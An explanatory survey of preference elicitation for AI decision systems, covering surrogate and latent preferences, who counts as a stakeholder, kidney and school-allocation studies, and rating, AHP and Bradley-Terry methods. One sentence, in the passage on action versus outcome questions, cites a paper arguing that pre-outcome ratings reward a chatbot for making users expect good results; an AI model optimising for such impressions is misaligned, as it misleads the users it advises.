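# Eliciting stakeholder preferences for AI decision systems

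## Preferences, surrogates and decisions: the basic setup

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by collecting their ratings, comparisons, rankings or past choices. Designers of AI decision systems use it when a system has to choose on behalf of others, for example when it allocates donor organs, grants loans or decides which cases an agency handles first. Such a system can predict the probable results of each possible action, but predictions do not settle which result is better, or for whom. The designers also need to know how much the people concerned value each result. They cannot measure this value directly, so they estimate it from people's responses and past choices, and the system then treats the estimate as the value itself.

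### The parts of the system

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) set out a general form for these systems. They define a stakeholder as any person, group or institution that the system's decisions affect. Each case has a context, the facts that hold before the decision, such as an applicant's income and credit history. The system picks an action from a list, and an outcome follows. In their lending example, the actions are to grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the outcomes are full, partial or no repayment.

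An outcome model, written f, takes a context and an action and returns a probability for each outcome. It learns from historical records of the case, what the institution did and what happened next. Conventional decision software uses little more than this model and recommends whichever action makes a good outcome most likely. Vineis and colleagues add a reward model for each stakeholder i, written qᵢ, which takes a context, an action and an outcome and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how desirable that stakeholder finds the combination. Stakeholders need separate models because they value the same event differently. In the lending case, the bank cares about repayment, the applicant about getting the money, and the regulator about financial stability and access to credit for vulnerable groups.

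Historical records cannot supply these scores because they contain only one action and one outcome per case. The system has to compare actions that nobody took, so stakeholders must also score combinations that never occurred. When there are too many to score, they score a sample and the reward model predicts the rest.

The two kinds of model meet in the expected reward of an action a in context x:

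E[qᵢ(a | x)] = Σₒ P(o | x, a) · qᵢ(x, a, o)

For each action, the system takes every possible outcome o, multiplies the probability that f predicts by the score that qᵢ assigns, and adds up the products. If there is only one stakeholder, it takes the action with the highest total, but if there are several, it first needs a rule for combining their totals. *Beyond Predictions* compares such rules in experiments that use reward values its authors chose.

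### Three layers: R, S and q

The formula uses a learned reward model, q, which is two steps away from what a stakeholder values. The November 2025 version of the framework states this as an assumption, which Vineis and colleagues call the surrogate preference model. The latent preference, R, is how much the stakeholder actually values each action and outcome. The elicited surrogate, S, is the valuation that a given elicitation method would yield with unlimited data. A statistician then obtains q by fitting a model to the finite set of answers at hand. Vineis and colleagues list direct feedback, behavioural traces and rankings as possible sources for S. They accept that the distance between S and R depends on the method, and they take the accuracy of S as given.

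The total error then splits in two:

q − R = (q − S) + (S − R)

The first bracket is the fitting error, which shrinks as designers collect more answers and fit better models. The second is the elicitation gap, which more answers of the same kind do not change. An earlier version of the framework had no second bracket. It assumed that the signals reflect genuine preferences (S = R) and bounded the average distance between q and R by a quantity that depends on sample size, coverage and model capacity. Enough data solves the problem under that assumption, but if the assumption is false, a designer can reduce the fitting error to zero and still have the wrong values. The usual check, testing q on answers held back from training, will not reveal this because it compares q with more output of the same elicitation method.

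Suppose a lender must decide on one loan application, and the outcome model correctly estimates the probability of repayment at 0.8. The lender rates a repaid loan 1, a default 0 and a refusal 0.5. Lending has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and refusing has a certain value of 0.5, so the system lends. But if the lender's latent value for refusing is 0.85, refusing is the better action, and the system has chosen wrongly despite a correct prediction. The table adds a reward model with some fitting error and shows that this error matters little here.

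| Layer | Loan repaid | Default | Refusal | Expected value of lending | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent preference R | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Elicited surrogate S | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Lend |
| Learned model q | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.79 | Lend |

More ratings would move the 0.52 towards 0.50, away from the lender's real value. The regret, the latent value lost by taking the wrong action, is only 0.05 in this case, but the mistake is systematic. A system working from S lends to everyone whose chance of repayment exceeds 0.5, while this lender would want to refuse everyone below 0.85, so the system wrongly lends to every applicant between those two figures.

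A lender may rate refusal at 0.5 but value it at 0.85 because the rating task presents each result separately. Refusal looks middling next to a repaid loan and a default, and the task never asks the lender to weigh a safe refusal against a one-in-five chance of losing the money. Bets with the same average result can also differ greatly in risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same bet. A designer can include dislike of risk in the values, as the 0.85 does, though the paper does not favour that approach. With either approach, the elicitation has to identify the lender's attitude to risk before the formula can use it.

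Comparisons between results can settle less than ratings do. If a lender ranks repayment above refusal and refusal above default, that order fits 0.5 and 0.85 equally well. *UBP2* (2026) describes the same problem in preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns what to aim for from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Comparisons show which of two options is better but not the scale of the reward, so many reward functions fit the same answers. The paper therefore calls the learned function a proxy and keeps "true reward" for the unobserved one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. There, the reward model approximates human preferences, and the ground-truth reward stays unobserved. *UBP2* defines the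 true reward as whatever generates the comparisons, so its two layers leave no room for an elicitation gap, which the loan case needs as a third.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use the terms "validity" and "reliability", which help to distinguish the two errors. A method is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent and reproducible. Poor reliability adds noise to the answers, much of which a larger sample can average out. An elicitation gap is a failure of validity, so even a perfectly reliable method can have a large one.

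### Stated and revealed preference

The two broad kinds of evidence for S are stated preferences, which people report in answer to questions, and revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices or other behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces the idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. People may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Choices are also imperfect evidence, because people make them with limited time and knowledge, so a choice can reflect a slip or a false belief as well as a preference.

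*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people's choices and their written instructions produce equally accurate surrogates. Its 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in a similar set. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's choices, and another received the written instructions. The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the participant's later choices, compared with 71 per cent for the agent given the instructions. As few as two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Much of the gap came from how participants wrote their instructions, since an agent following AI-written instructions did about as well as the one with the choice data.

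Results varied a lot between participants. Choices worked better than instructions for about half of them, instructions worked better for a quarter, and there was no difference for the rest. Participants were also no better than chance at picking the agent that worked better for them. Because the experiment used behaviour as its measure of success, it shows only that past choices predict later choices slightly better than instructions do, not that choices are closer to R.

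The two kinds of evidence diverged more sharply in data on chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Information about the individual improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model pooled across everyone improved it by 1.11. People's stated priorities tracked how they perceived the responses but were a poor guide to the measurable features that earned high ratings.

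S therefore always depends on the method used to elicit it. A lender's ratings give one surrogate and the lender's past decisions give another. Where the two differ, at least one must differ from R, and finding out which requires some account of what R is.

### What "latent preference" can mean

Writers use the term "latent preference" in at least three senses, and not all of them agree that latent preferences exist. *Preference Identification* (2018) reports that some economists think preferences are just choices.

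On the least demanding interpretation, R is the stable part of noisy choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) models people who measure their own utility with a random error and then maximise the mismeasured version. Random utility models have the same structure, in that a person picks the option whose utility is highest after random noise is added. An error here is a departure from the person's usual pattern, and it averages out over repeated observations. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people also depart from their best option in systematic ways, through framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities. Repeated observation does not remove these biases, so an analyst who equates R with the stable part of choice counts them as preferences.

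On a more demanding reading, R is what the person would want if informed and reflective. The economist John Harsanyi held this view. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he separates actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron's actual preference is for medication B, which he asks for because he believes it is the best treatment, but it would do almost nothing for him. His informed preference is for medication A, which is in fact the best treatment.

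Designers also have to choose how much information and reflection to require. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which rest on accurate information and considered judgement, from ideal ones, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. The informed standard is weaker. It tolerates some ignorance and inconsistency, and is easier to connect to a real person. Neither kind of preference can be observed directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that a designer who aims at informed preferences has to pass the observed ones through a corrective filter, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the whole attempt to reconstruct what people would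 have chosen had they reasoned correctly.

R can also mean the person's well-being, or what is ultimately good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* entry lists three standard theories of well-being: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of objective goods. If satisfying informed preferences is what makes a life go well, as Fumagalli argues, this reading is equivalent to the previous one. If well-being is instead a list of objective goods, which might include health, security and education, the two readings can differ. The strongest reason to distinguish them is adaptation. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with deprivation may become reconciled to it and want less. A system that faithfully served their expressed preferences would then give them less.

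What counts as an error depends on which of these readings we choose. Suppose Ron answers the same question ten times, asking for B nine times and A once. If R is the stable part of his choices, the request for A is the error, and a reward model that scores B higher is accurate. If R is his informed preference for A, the nine requests for B are the errors, and the same reward model has an elicitation gap. The readings also differ in Harsanyi's example of an addict who has decided after careful thought to quit but keeps giving in. The addict's stable pattern is to take the drug, but Harsanyi counts the decision to quit as the real preference. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. That preference was informed and considered, but someone who equates well-being with pleasure would still say it was bad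 for him.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that if preferences operate at several levels, it is unclear which should have authority. Data on preferences cannot settle this question, and the answer can change whether a decision was right. Suppose the lender's 0.85 for refusing rests on a mistaken belief about how much a default costs, and that the lender would put refusal at 0.6 if they knew the true cost. The system was wrong to lend if R is the stable part of the lender's choices, but lending at 0.8 was right if R is the lender's informed preference, even though the surrogate's 0.5 is still slightly off.

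## Deciding whose preferences to ask about, and over what

Before asking any questions, designers choose who counts as a stakeholder, who answers for those who cannot, and which actions, outcomes and attributes to ask about. An attribute is a feature of an option that may count for or against it, such as a patient's waiting time. Any person or concern these choices leave out is also missing from the surrogate S.

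### Who counts and who answers

Most systems affect far more people than a designer can ask. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the legal term "standing" to mean the right to have one's views included. One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants, who gain from a quick journey while the resulting pollution affects everyone else. He cites a study in which programming alone changed a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent.

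Baum argues that designers cannot leave the question of standing to the people they consult, because someone must first decide whom to consult. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent members of the public who lack technical expertise. They would let a democratic body, such as a deliberative council, decide how much weight each group gets. More people would then share the decision, but someone would still have to choose the council.

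Some stakeholders cannot answer. Baum thinks that leaving out children may do limited harm if their parents have a say, since parents invest heavily in them. He is more worried about future generations, whose interests people tend to discount. Vineis and colleagues use a parent as a stand-in for the infant in their healthcare example, where a system decides which infants receive home visits meant to raise their cognitive test scores. The stakeholders are the healthcare provider, a policy maker and the parent, so the infant has no reward model. A real parent's answers would also reflect the parent's own interests, such as the inconvenience of the visits. Designers can ask the parent separately what is best for the child and what the parent wants, but the first answer is still the parent's judgement.

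A group can also be missing from the data even when its preferences are supposed to count. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied how San Francisco assigned children to public schools. They recruited 13 parents through online parenting groups. All 12 who gave demographic details came from households with at least one university degree, and none identified as Black, although the district's main aim was to reduce racial segregation. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

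The district's own records were uneven too. Families could rank as many schools as they liked, and those from the areas with the lowest-scoring schools listed 5.5 on average, compared with 11.6 for everyone else. These families may have had less time to research schools, or they may have been confident of a place because the district gave them priority.

### Asking about actions or about outcomes

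A designer can ask people whether a patient should have a transplant, or how good each possible result of the transplant would be. To answer the first question, people have to predict the transplant's results, and that prediction becomes part of their answer.

Suppose Ana and Ben must each say whether a patient should accept a kidney of doubtful quality or stay on dialysis. Both score a working kidney 1 and a failed one 0. They disagree about how bad dialysis is and how likely the kidney is to work. The system's outcome model estimates an 80 per cent chance that it will work.

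| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score for staying on dialysis | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Own estimate that the kidney will work | 50% | 80% |
| Answer when asked about the action | Dialysis (0.6 beats 0.5) | Dialysis (0.9 beats 0.8) |
| Best action from own scores and the model's 80% | Transplant (0.8 beats 0.6) | Dialysis (0.9 beats 0.8) |

Ana and Ben give the same answer, but Ana would change hers if she accepted the model's estimate. A question about action a in context x elicits Σₒ bᵢ(o | x, a) · Rᵢ(x, a, o), where bᵢ is the person's own belief about how likely each outcome is. The system needs Rᵢ alone, to combine with its own probabilities, but it cannot recover Rᵢ from the total. If a designer enters Ana's 0.5 as her score for every outcome of a transplant, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the outcome model predicts.

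People's ratings of a chatbot's advice also mix values with beliefs when they rate it before seeing how it turns out. *RLHS* (2025) argues that such ratings reward a chatbot for making users expect a good result. It proposes simulating the user taking the advice and seeing the consequences before giving a rating. Parents' rankings of schools mix values with beliefs too. Robertson and colleagues found that parents judged schools partly by other parents' opinions, stereotypes and published test scores, so a low rank can reflect a false belief about a school.

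When designers ask people only about outcomes, the decision depends on the system's predictions instead of theirs. Suppose Ana is a transplant nurse who has seen many such kidneys fail, and her estimate of a 50 per cent chance of success is correct. A system that combines her outcome scores with its own mistaken estimate of 80 per cent will recommend a transplant that she would rightly have refused. If designers have reason to doubt the outcome model, they should also ask people what they expect to happen and look into large disagreements.

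People may also care about an action apart from its results. Someone may think it unfair to pass over the patient who has waited longest, even if another patient would gain more years of life. Questions about health outcomes alone would not reveal this concern. The reward model of Vineis and colleagues can represent it because the model scores the context, action and outcome together. The matching question describes all three: "Suppose this patient received the kidney ahead of someone who had waited longer, and it worked. How good would that be?"

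### How people decide who should get a kidney

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues examined how people reach such judgements. They interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 and asked each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for kidney allocation. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing between two patients in each of three comparisons.

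The profiles listed six attributes: years of life the patient would gain, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. In the first comparison, two attributes that the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier survey in which many people changed their answers between sessions. This group also split on them, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

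When the choice was hard, eight participants decided based on one prominent attribute. In the third comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. Four others used a points system. One counted three points for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life should weigh more.

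Many participants simplified the profiles before they decided. Some ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Most said their approach was best described as weighting the attributes and comparing the totals, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much.

Four participants said they needed more information to judge firmly and that it might change their choice. The profiles also lacked details that participants had called important. Two thought child dependents mattered mainly when they were young, but the profiles gave no ages. Another thought obesity should count differently if it had a medical or genetic cause, but the profiles did not mention causes.

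Four participants changed their minds about an attribute during the interview. Two revised their views on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A third had said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A developer quoted in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) saw similar changes while building a system to allocate resources. Some stakeholders at first wanted resources near their own homes, but after comparing pairs of options, they wondered whether poverty and income should also count.

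The timing of a question therefore affects S. If R is what a person would want after reflection, a later answer is probably better evidence, provided the discussion informed the person and didn't just pressure them towards a view. A designer who records answers before and after discussion can at least see how much they changed. The interviews covered only 20 volunteers, too few to show how common any of these strategies is. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons people gave may differ from their actual reasons.

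### Attributes that people guess

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) repeats a warning that if designers describe the options badly, the results cannot reflect participants' true judgements. One reason is that people guess missing attributes from the ones they can see. For example, a participant in the kidney study justified choosing patient A by imagining that the extra 10 years would see a child into young adulthood, though the profile did not give the dependent's age.

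In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) analysed this problem in political surveys. To test whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, researchers describe a country as "a democracy" to some respondents and "not a democracy" to others. But the label also changes where respondents think the country is, so researchers cannot attribute the whole difference between the two groups to democracy.

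The same process distorts the weights in a reward model. Suppose a person's value for giving a patient the kidney is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, but the survey shows only attribute x₁. If the person guesses that x₂ rises by γ for each unit of x₁, the fitted weight on x₁ will be

β₁ + β₂γ

The second term comes from the missing attribute. Many participants in the kidney study treated age as a proxy for life expectancy. Someone might care only about years of life gained, at one point per year, and assume that each extra year of age reduces the gain by half a year. In a survey that shows only age, this person's fitted weight on age is 0 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which looks like a preference for the young even though the person does not care about age itself.

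The weight on age works as long as age predicts the years gained in the way this person assumes. It fails when the choice is between a healthy 70-year-old who would gain 12 years and a 50-year-old with another illness who would gain 6. The model scores the younger patient 10 points higher, while the person would score the older one 6 points higher. This error is part of the elicitation gap, and it can do more harm when a system optimises on the attributes it has.

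An attribute can also mean different things to different people. In the kidney study, some participants valued time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of time spent suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve those who had waited longest. If the hospital later adds a direct measure of urgency, the weight on waiting time should fall for people who used it to judge urgency and stay the same for those who cared about fairness. Survey answers alone do not show which reason a participant had.

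Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details held beliefs constant about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Describing a situation in which chance had determined the attribute worked more broadly, though it raised other problems. Dafoe and colleagues also recommend asking respondents what they believe about the unstated attributes. In a kidney survey that shows only age, designers could ask respondents how many years of life they think each patient would gain.

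Showing every attribute would not solve the problem either, because people already ignore parts of a six-line profile. Some attributes are also contentious. Almost all participants in the kidney study said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count, but they disagreed about criminal records. A designer who includes criminal records in the profile has already treated them as something that may count.

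### When none of the options is acceptable

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) object to the list of options itself. San Francisco let families rank any of its 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as capacity and priority rules allowed. This assumes that a ranking contains everything relevant about a family's needs, but a ranking only compares the schools that exist. A family that values three schools at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 submits the same list as one that values them at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

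The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for them. Families could not express this on a ranking form. Distance also limited their choices. One parent without a car said a suggested school, three blocks uphill, was too far to take a kindergartner with special needs in the rain.

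Judged by satisfied preferences, the system served disadvantaged children well. In 2017, 96 per cent of those with priority got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. Yet at the schools where these children enrolled, an average of 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 per cent at other children's schools. Robertson and colleagues caution that test scores are a rough measure of a school and that their data cannot fully explain the families' choices. Some families may have cared most about closeness or a familiar community. We cannot distinguish them, from the rankings alone, from families who wanted a better school but could not reach one.

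A "none of these" option can show when people reject all the alternatives, which a forced choice hides. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, gave 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes nine choices between lifestyle programmes with an opt-out and nine without. Of these patients, 21.4 per cent opted out every time they could. With only forced choices, researchers would have interpreted these patients' answers as preferences between programmes they might never join. But an opt-out does not show what people would want instead, and some may use it to avoid a difficult question.

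Robertson and Salehi still accept that eliciting preferences can build trust where stakeholders have fairly equal power, as in WeBuildAI, a project on distributing donated food. For schools, they suggest that families could weigh factors such as distance and language programmes, comment on the priority rules, and discuss changes to the system in public. Bachmann and colleagues likewise see aggregating preferences as one part of democratic control, in which the first collective decision is whether to build the system at all.

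This reply answers the objection only if the wider process can change the options. If families discuss the system at length but the list of schools stays the same, those who reject every school on it are no better off. Discussion also takes time, which the families with the fewest resources often lack. Robertson and Salehi therefore recommend keeping meetings short and addressing barriers such as transport and childcare.

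### What to fix and record before elicitation

- Who decided that a system should make these decisions, and whether the people affected could refuse it.
- Which stakeholders count, which do not and why, and who answers for those who cannot.
- How the designers will recruit respondents, and which groups they are likely to miss.
- The list of actions and outcomes, whether "none of these" is an allowed answer, and who can add an option.
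- Whether each question concerns an action, an outcome or both, and what predictions respondents will see.
- What each attribute is meant to measure, which attributes the designers left out, and how they will find out what respondents assume about them.
- What respondents will learn or discuss before answering, and whether they will also answer beforehand.

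## Asking directly: ratings, comparisons and rankings

Once designers know whom to ask and about what, they have to choose a question format. Suppose a hospital wants to know how a doctor judges ten patients as candidates for a kidney. It could ask her to rate the patients, compare them in pairs, rank them, or say how much each patient attribute matters to her. These formats differ in how much effort they take and in how they typically distort the answers.

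| Format | What the doctor does | What comes back | Effort for ten patients | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each patient | A level for each patient | 10 scores | People use the scale differently |
| Importance weights | States how much each attribute matters | Attribute weights | Depends only on the number of attributes | Importance changes with the range of the attribute |
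| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two patients | The order of one pair | Up to 45 choices | Answers to close pairs are nearly random |
| Ranking | Sorts a list | The order of every pair in it | One long task | Places in the middle are less reliable |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and worst of a small group | Most of the order within the group | Two picks per group | "Best" and "worst" can rest on different reasons |
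| Gamble | Chooses between a sure result and a lottery | Strength of preference | About 40 choices | People misjudge probabilities |

### Ratings

A few ratings are often enough to separate good options from bad ones. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that ratings can also be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. But ratings are poor at ordering options of similar quality, and a thumbs-up from a strict rater means something different from a thumbs-up from a generous one.

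Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculated how many raters it takes to rank items from coarse ratings. In their model every item has a score between 0 and 1, everyone agrees on the order, and a rater approves an item if its score exceeds the rater's own threshold. Suppose two patients have scores of 0.70 and 0.72. Only a rater whose threshold lies between those scores will rate them differently. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes 50 raters on average to find one who separates the pair. The number of raters needed to order n items almost perfectly is proportional to n², whereas about n log n comparisons would be enough. The ratings in the model contain no noise, so so many raters are needed only because the scale is coarse and the thresholds are unknown. A single doctor's yes-or-no answers can never show the order of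 the patients within her "yes" group.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared experts' scores for paintings with their pairwise judgements. The experts agreed with one another more in pairwise judgements on all five aspects. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most where the criteria are vague. Higher agreement is evidence that pairwise judgements are more reliable, but it does not show that they are more valid.

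Ratings also record how good someone thinks each option is, which comparisons and rankings do not. For example, a doctor who thinks none of the ten patients should receive this kidney can give all ten low scores. Goldberger and Rudi therefore combine the formats, using ratings first to find the contenders and comparisons later to put them in order.

### Importance weights and the analytic hierarchy process

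The doctor can also state how much each attribute matters, for example by dividing 100 points between them, instead of judging patients. This takes little effort because the same answers apply to any number of patients. But an attribute's importance depends on its range. Suppose she thinks each year of life gained should add one point to a patient's score, and each year on the waiting list half a point. If waits vary by 10 years and gains by 20, waiting can change the score by 5 points and gains can change it by 20, so gains seem four times as important. If gains vary by only 2 years, waiting seems more important, although her preferences are the same.

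Questions about importance should therefore mention amounts. *Measuring Quality of Public Hospitals in Croatia Using a Multi-Criteria Approach* gives an example in which experts say which matters more, cutting the readmission rate by 5 per cent or cutting the average hospital stay by one day, and how much more it matters.

That question comes from the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Respondents compare attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and the method converts these ratios into weights. Suppose the doctor judges medical urgency twice as important as years of life gained, years gained three times as important as waiting time, and urgency four times as important as waiting time. Each entry in the table is the importance of the row's attribute divided by that of the column's.

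| | Urgency | Years gained | Waiting time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Years gained | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Waiting time | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

The weights are the matrix's main eigenvector, which is the set of weights whose proportions stay the same when the matrix multiplies it. With three attributes, a shortcut gives the same result. Each attribute's weight is the cube root of the product of the entries in its row, divided by the sum of all three cube roots. The cube roots here are 2, 1.14 and 0.44, which add up to 3.58, so urgency gets 2/3.58 = 0.56.

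The doctor's answers do not quite fit together, since 2 × 3 implies that urgency is six times as important as waiting time, not four. The method measures this with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of attributes n if the answers are perfectly consistent and exceeds it otherwise. Here λ is 3.018:

consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1) = 0.018/2 = 0.009

Dividing the consistency index by 0.58, the usual figure for the average index of random three-attribute matrices, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016. Analysts normally accept ratios below 0.10. If the doctor had called urgency and waiting time equally important, the ratio would have been 0.32. In *An Investigation of Human Errors in Medication Adverse Event Improvement Priority*, experts repeated the assessment whenever the ratio exceeded 0.1.

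The check can also reject honest answers because the scale stops at 9. Suppose a doctor's true weights are in the ratio 25 to 5 to 1. She correctly gives 5 for each neighbouring pair, but when comparing the first with the third she can give only 9 instead of 25. Her consistency ratio is 0.101, just above the limit, and the method estimates her top weight at 74 per cent instead of 81. A low ratio does not prove the weights right either, because a respondent who imagined the wrong range for waiting times could still get a ratio of zero, the best possible.

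Despite these weaknesses, the method is popular in healthcare. *Automated Triage System for Intensive Care Admissions during the COVID-19 Pandemic* used it to weight the criteria for scoring how severe each patient's condition was, and the US transplant network used it in a survey on who should receive donated lungs.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

In a pairwise comparison, the doctor sees two patients and picks one. A set of n patients has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten patients and 4,950 for a hundred. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) recommends using every pair for almost all purposes if cost is not a constraint, but most surveys can include only a sample. Close pairs cause the most trouble, because a doctor who cannot choose between two patients still has to pick one unless the survey offers an "about equal"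 answer.

To turn choices into numbers, designers usually assume a random utility model. Suppose a doctor is choosing between patients A and B, whose fixed utilities for her are u_A and u_B. When she compares them, she acts on u_A + ε_A and u_B + ε_B, where the ε terms are random noise. She picks A if ε_B is less than ε_A + d, where d = u_A − u_B.

The result depends on the kind of noise. The standard choice is independent Gumbel noise, for which the probability that ε is at most z is exp(−e^(−z)). If ε_A happens to equal z, the probability that she picks A is exp(−e^(−(z + d))). Averaging over all values of z, each weighted by its probability density, gives

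P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)) · exp(−e^(−(z + d))) dz

Substituting t = e^(−z) simplifies this to an integral over t from 0 to infinity:

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the same probability can also be written as e^(u_A)/(e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)). Gaussian noise leads to the probit model instead (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*).

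Suppose A wins 75 of 100 choices against B. The odds are 3 to 1, so

u_A − u_B = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

With 100 independent choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. If B also wins 75 of 100 choices against C, the model puts A ahead of C by 2.20 and predicts that A will beat C 90 per cent of the time. A designer can test this prediction by asking stakeholders to choose between A and C.

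These utilities are measured in units of noise, so a difference of 1.10 can mean a weak preference with little noise or a strong one with a lot. A doctor who favoured A only slightly but always chose it would appear to have an infinitely strong preference. The model also uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every patient's utility would leave its predictions unchanged.

### Attribute weights from choices

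A model with one utility per patient cannot score a patient it has never seen. For that, designers assume that utility is a weighted sum of attributes, and estimate the weights from the choices. The formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ w_k (x_Ak − x_Bk)))

where x_Ak is patient A's value on attribute k and w_k is the weight on it. This is an ordinary logistic regression with the differences between the two patients as inputs. The software finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

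Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, reproduce a question from a kidney survey that shows how this works. Patient A works 10 hours a week, would gain 25 years of life, has 3 elderly dependents and has waited 5 years. Patient B works 30 hours, would also gain 25 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited 1 year. Suppose the weights are 0.01 per working hour, 0.1 per year gained, 0.3 per dependent and 0.2 per year waited. The difference in utility is

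0.01 × (−20) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.5

so the model predicts that the respondent will choose A with a probability of 82 per cent. The ratios of the weights show the trade-offs: a year of waiting counts as much as two years of life gained. This question cannot help to estimate the weight on years gained, because both patients would gain the same number. Designers therefore need pairs that differ on every attribute they care about, preferably in varying combinations.

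### Rankings and best-worst choices

If the doctor ranks ten patients, her list implies an order for all 45 pairs. These are not 45 separate pieces of evidence, since one misplaced patient can reverse several of them. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices instead. The doctor picks the best patient from the whole list, then the best of those who remain, and so on. For three patients, the probability of the order A, B, C is

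P(A, B, C) = e^(u_A)/(e^(u_A) + e^(u_B) + e^(u_C)) × e^(u_B)/(e^(u_B) + e^(u_C))

With only two patients, this reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example, where each patient was ahead of the next by ln 3, the three exponentials are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. The probability of the full order is therefore 9/13 × 3/4, or 52 per cent. If the doctor names only her first choice, the designer uses only the first factor. The designer can therefore fit the model to partial rankings, such as a top three, without guessing the rest.

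Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds between two patients do not depend on who else is on the list. This assumption can fail when patients resemble each other. Suppose a doctor is equally likely to choose A, who has waited longest, or B, who would gain the most years of life. If the list also includes a near-copy of B, the model gives each patient a one-in-three chance of coming first. But a doctor torn between waiting time and years gained would probably still put A first half the time.

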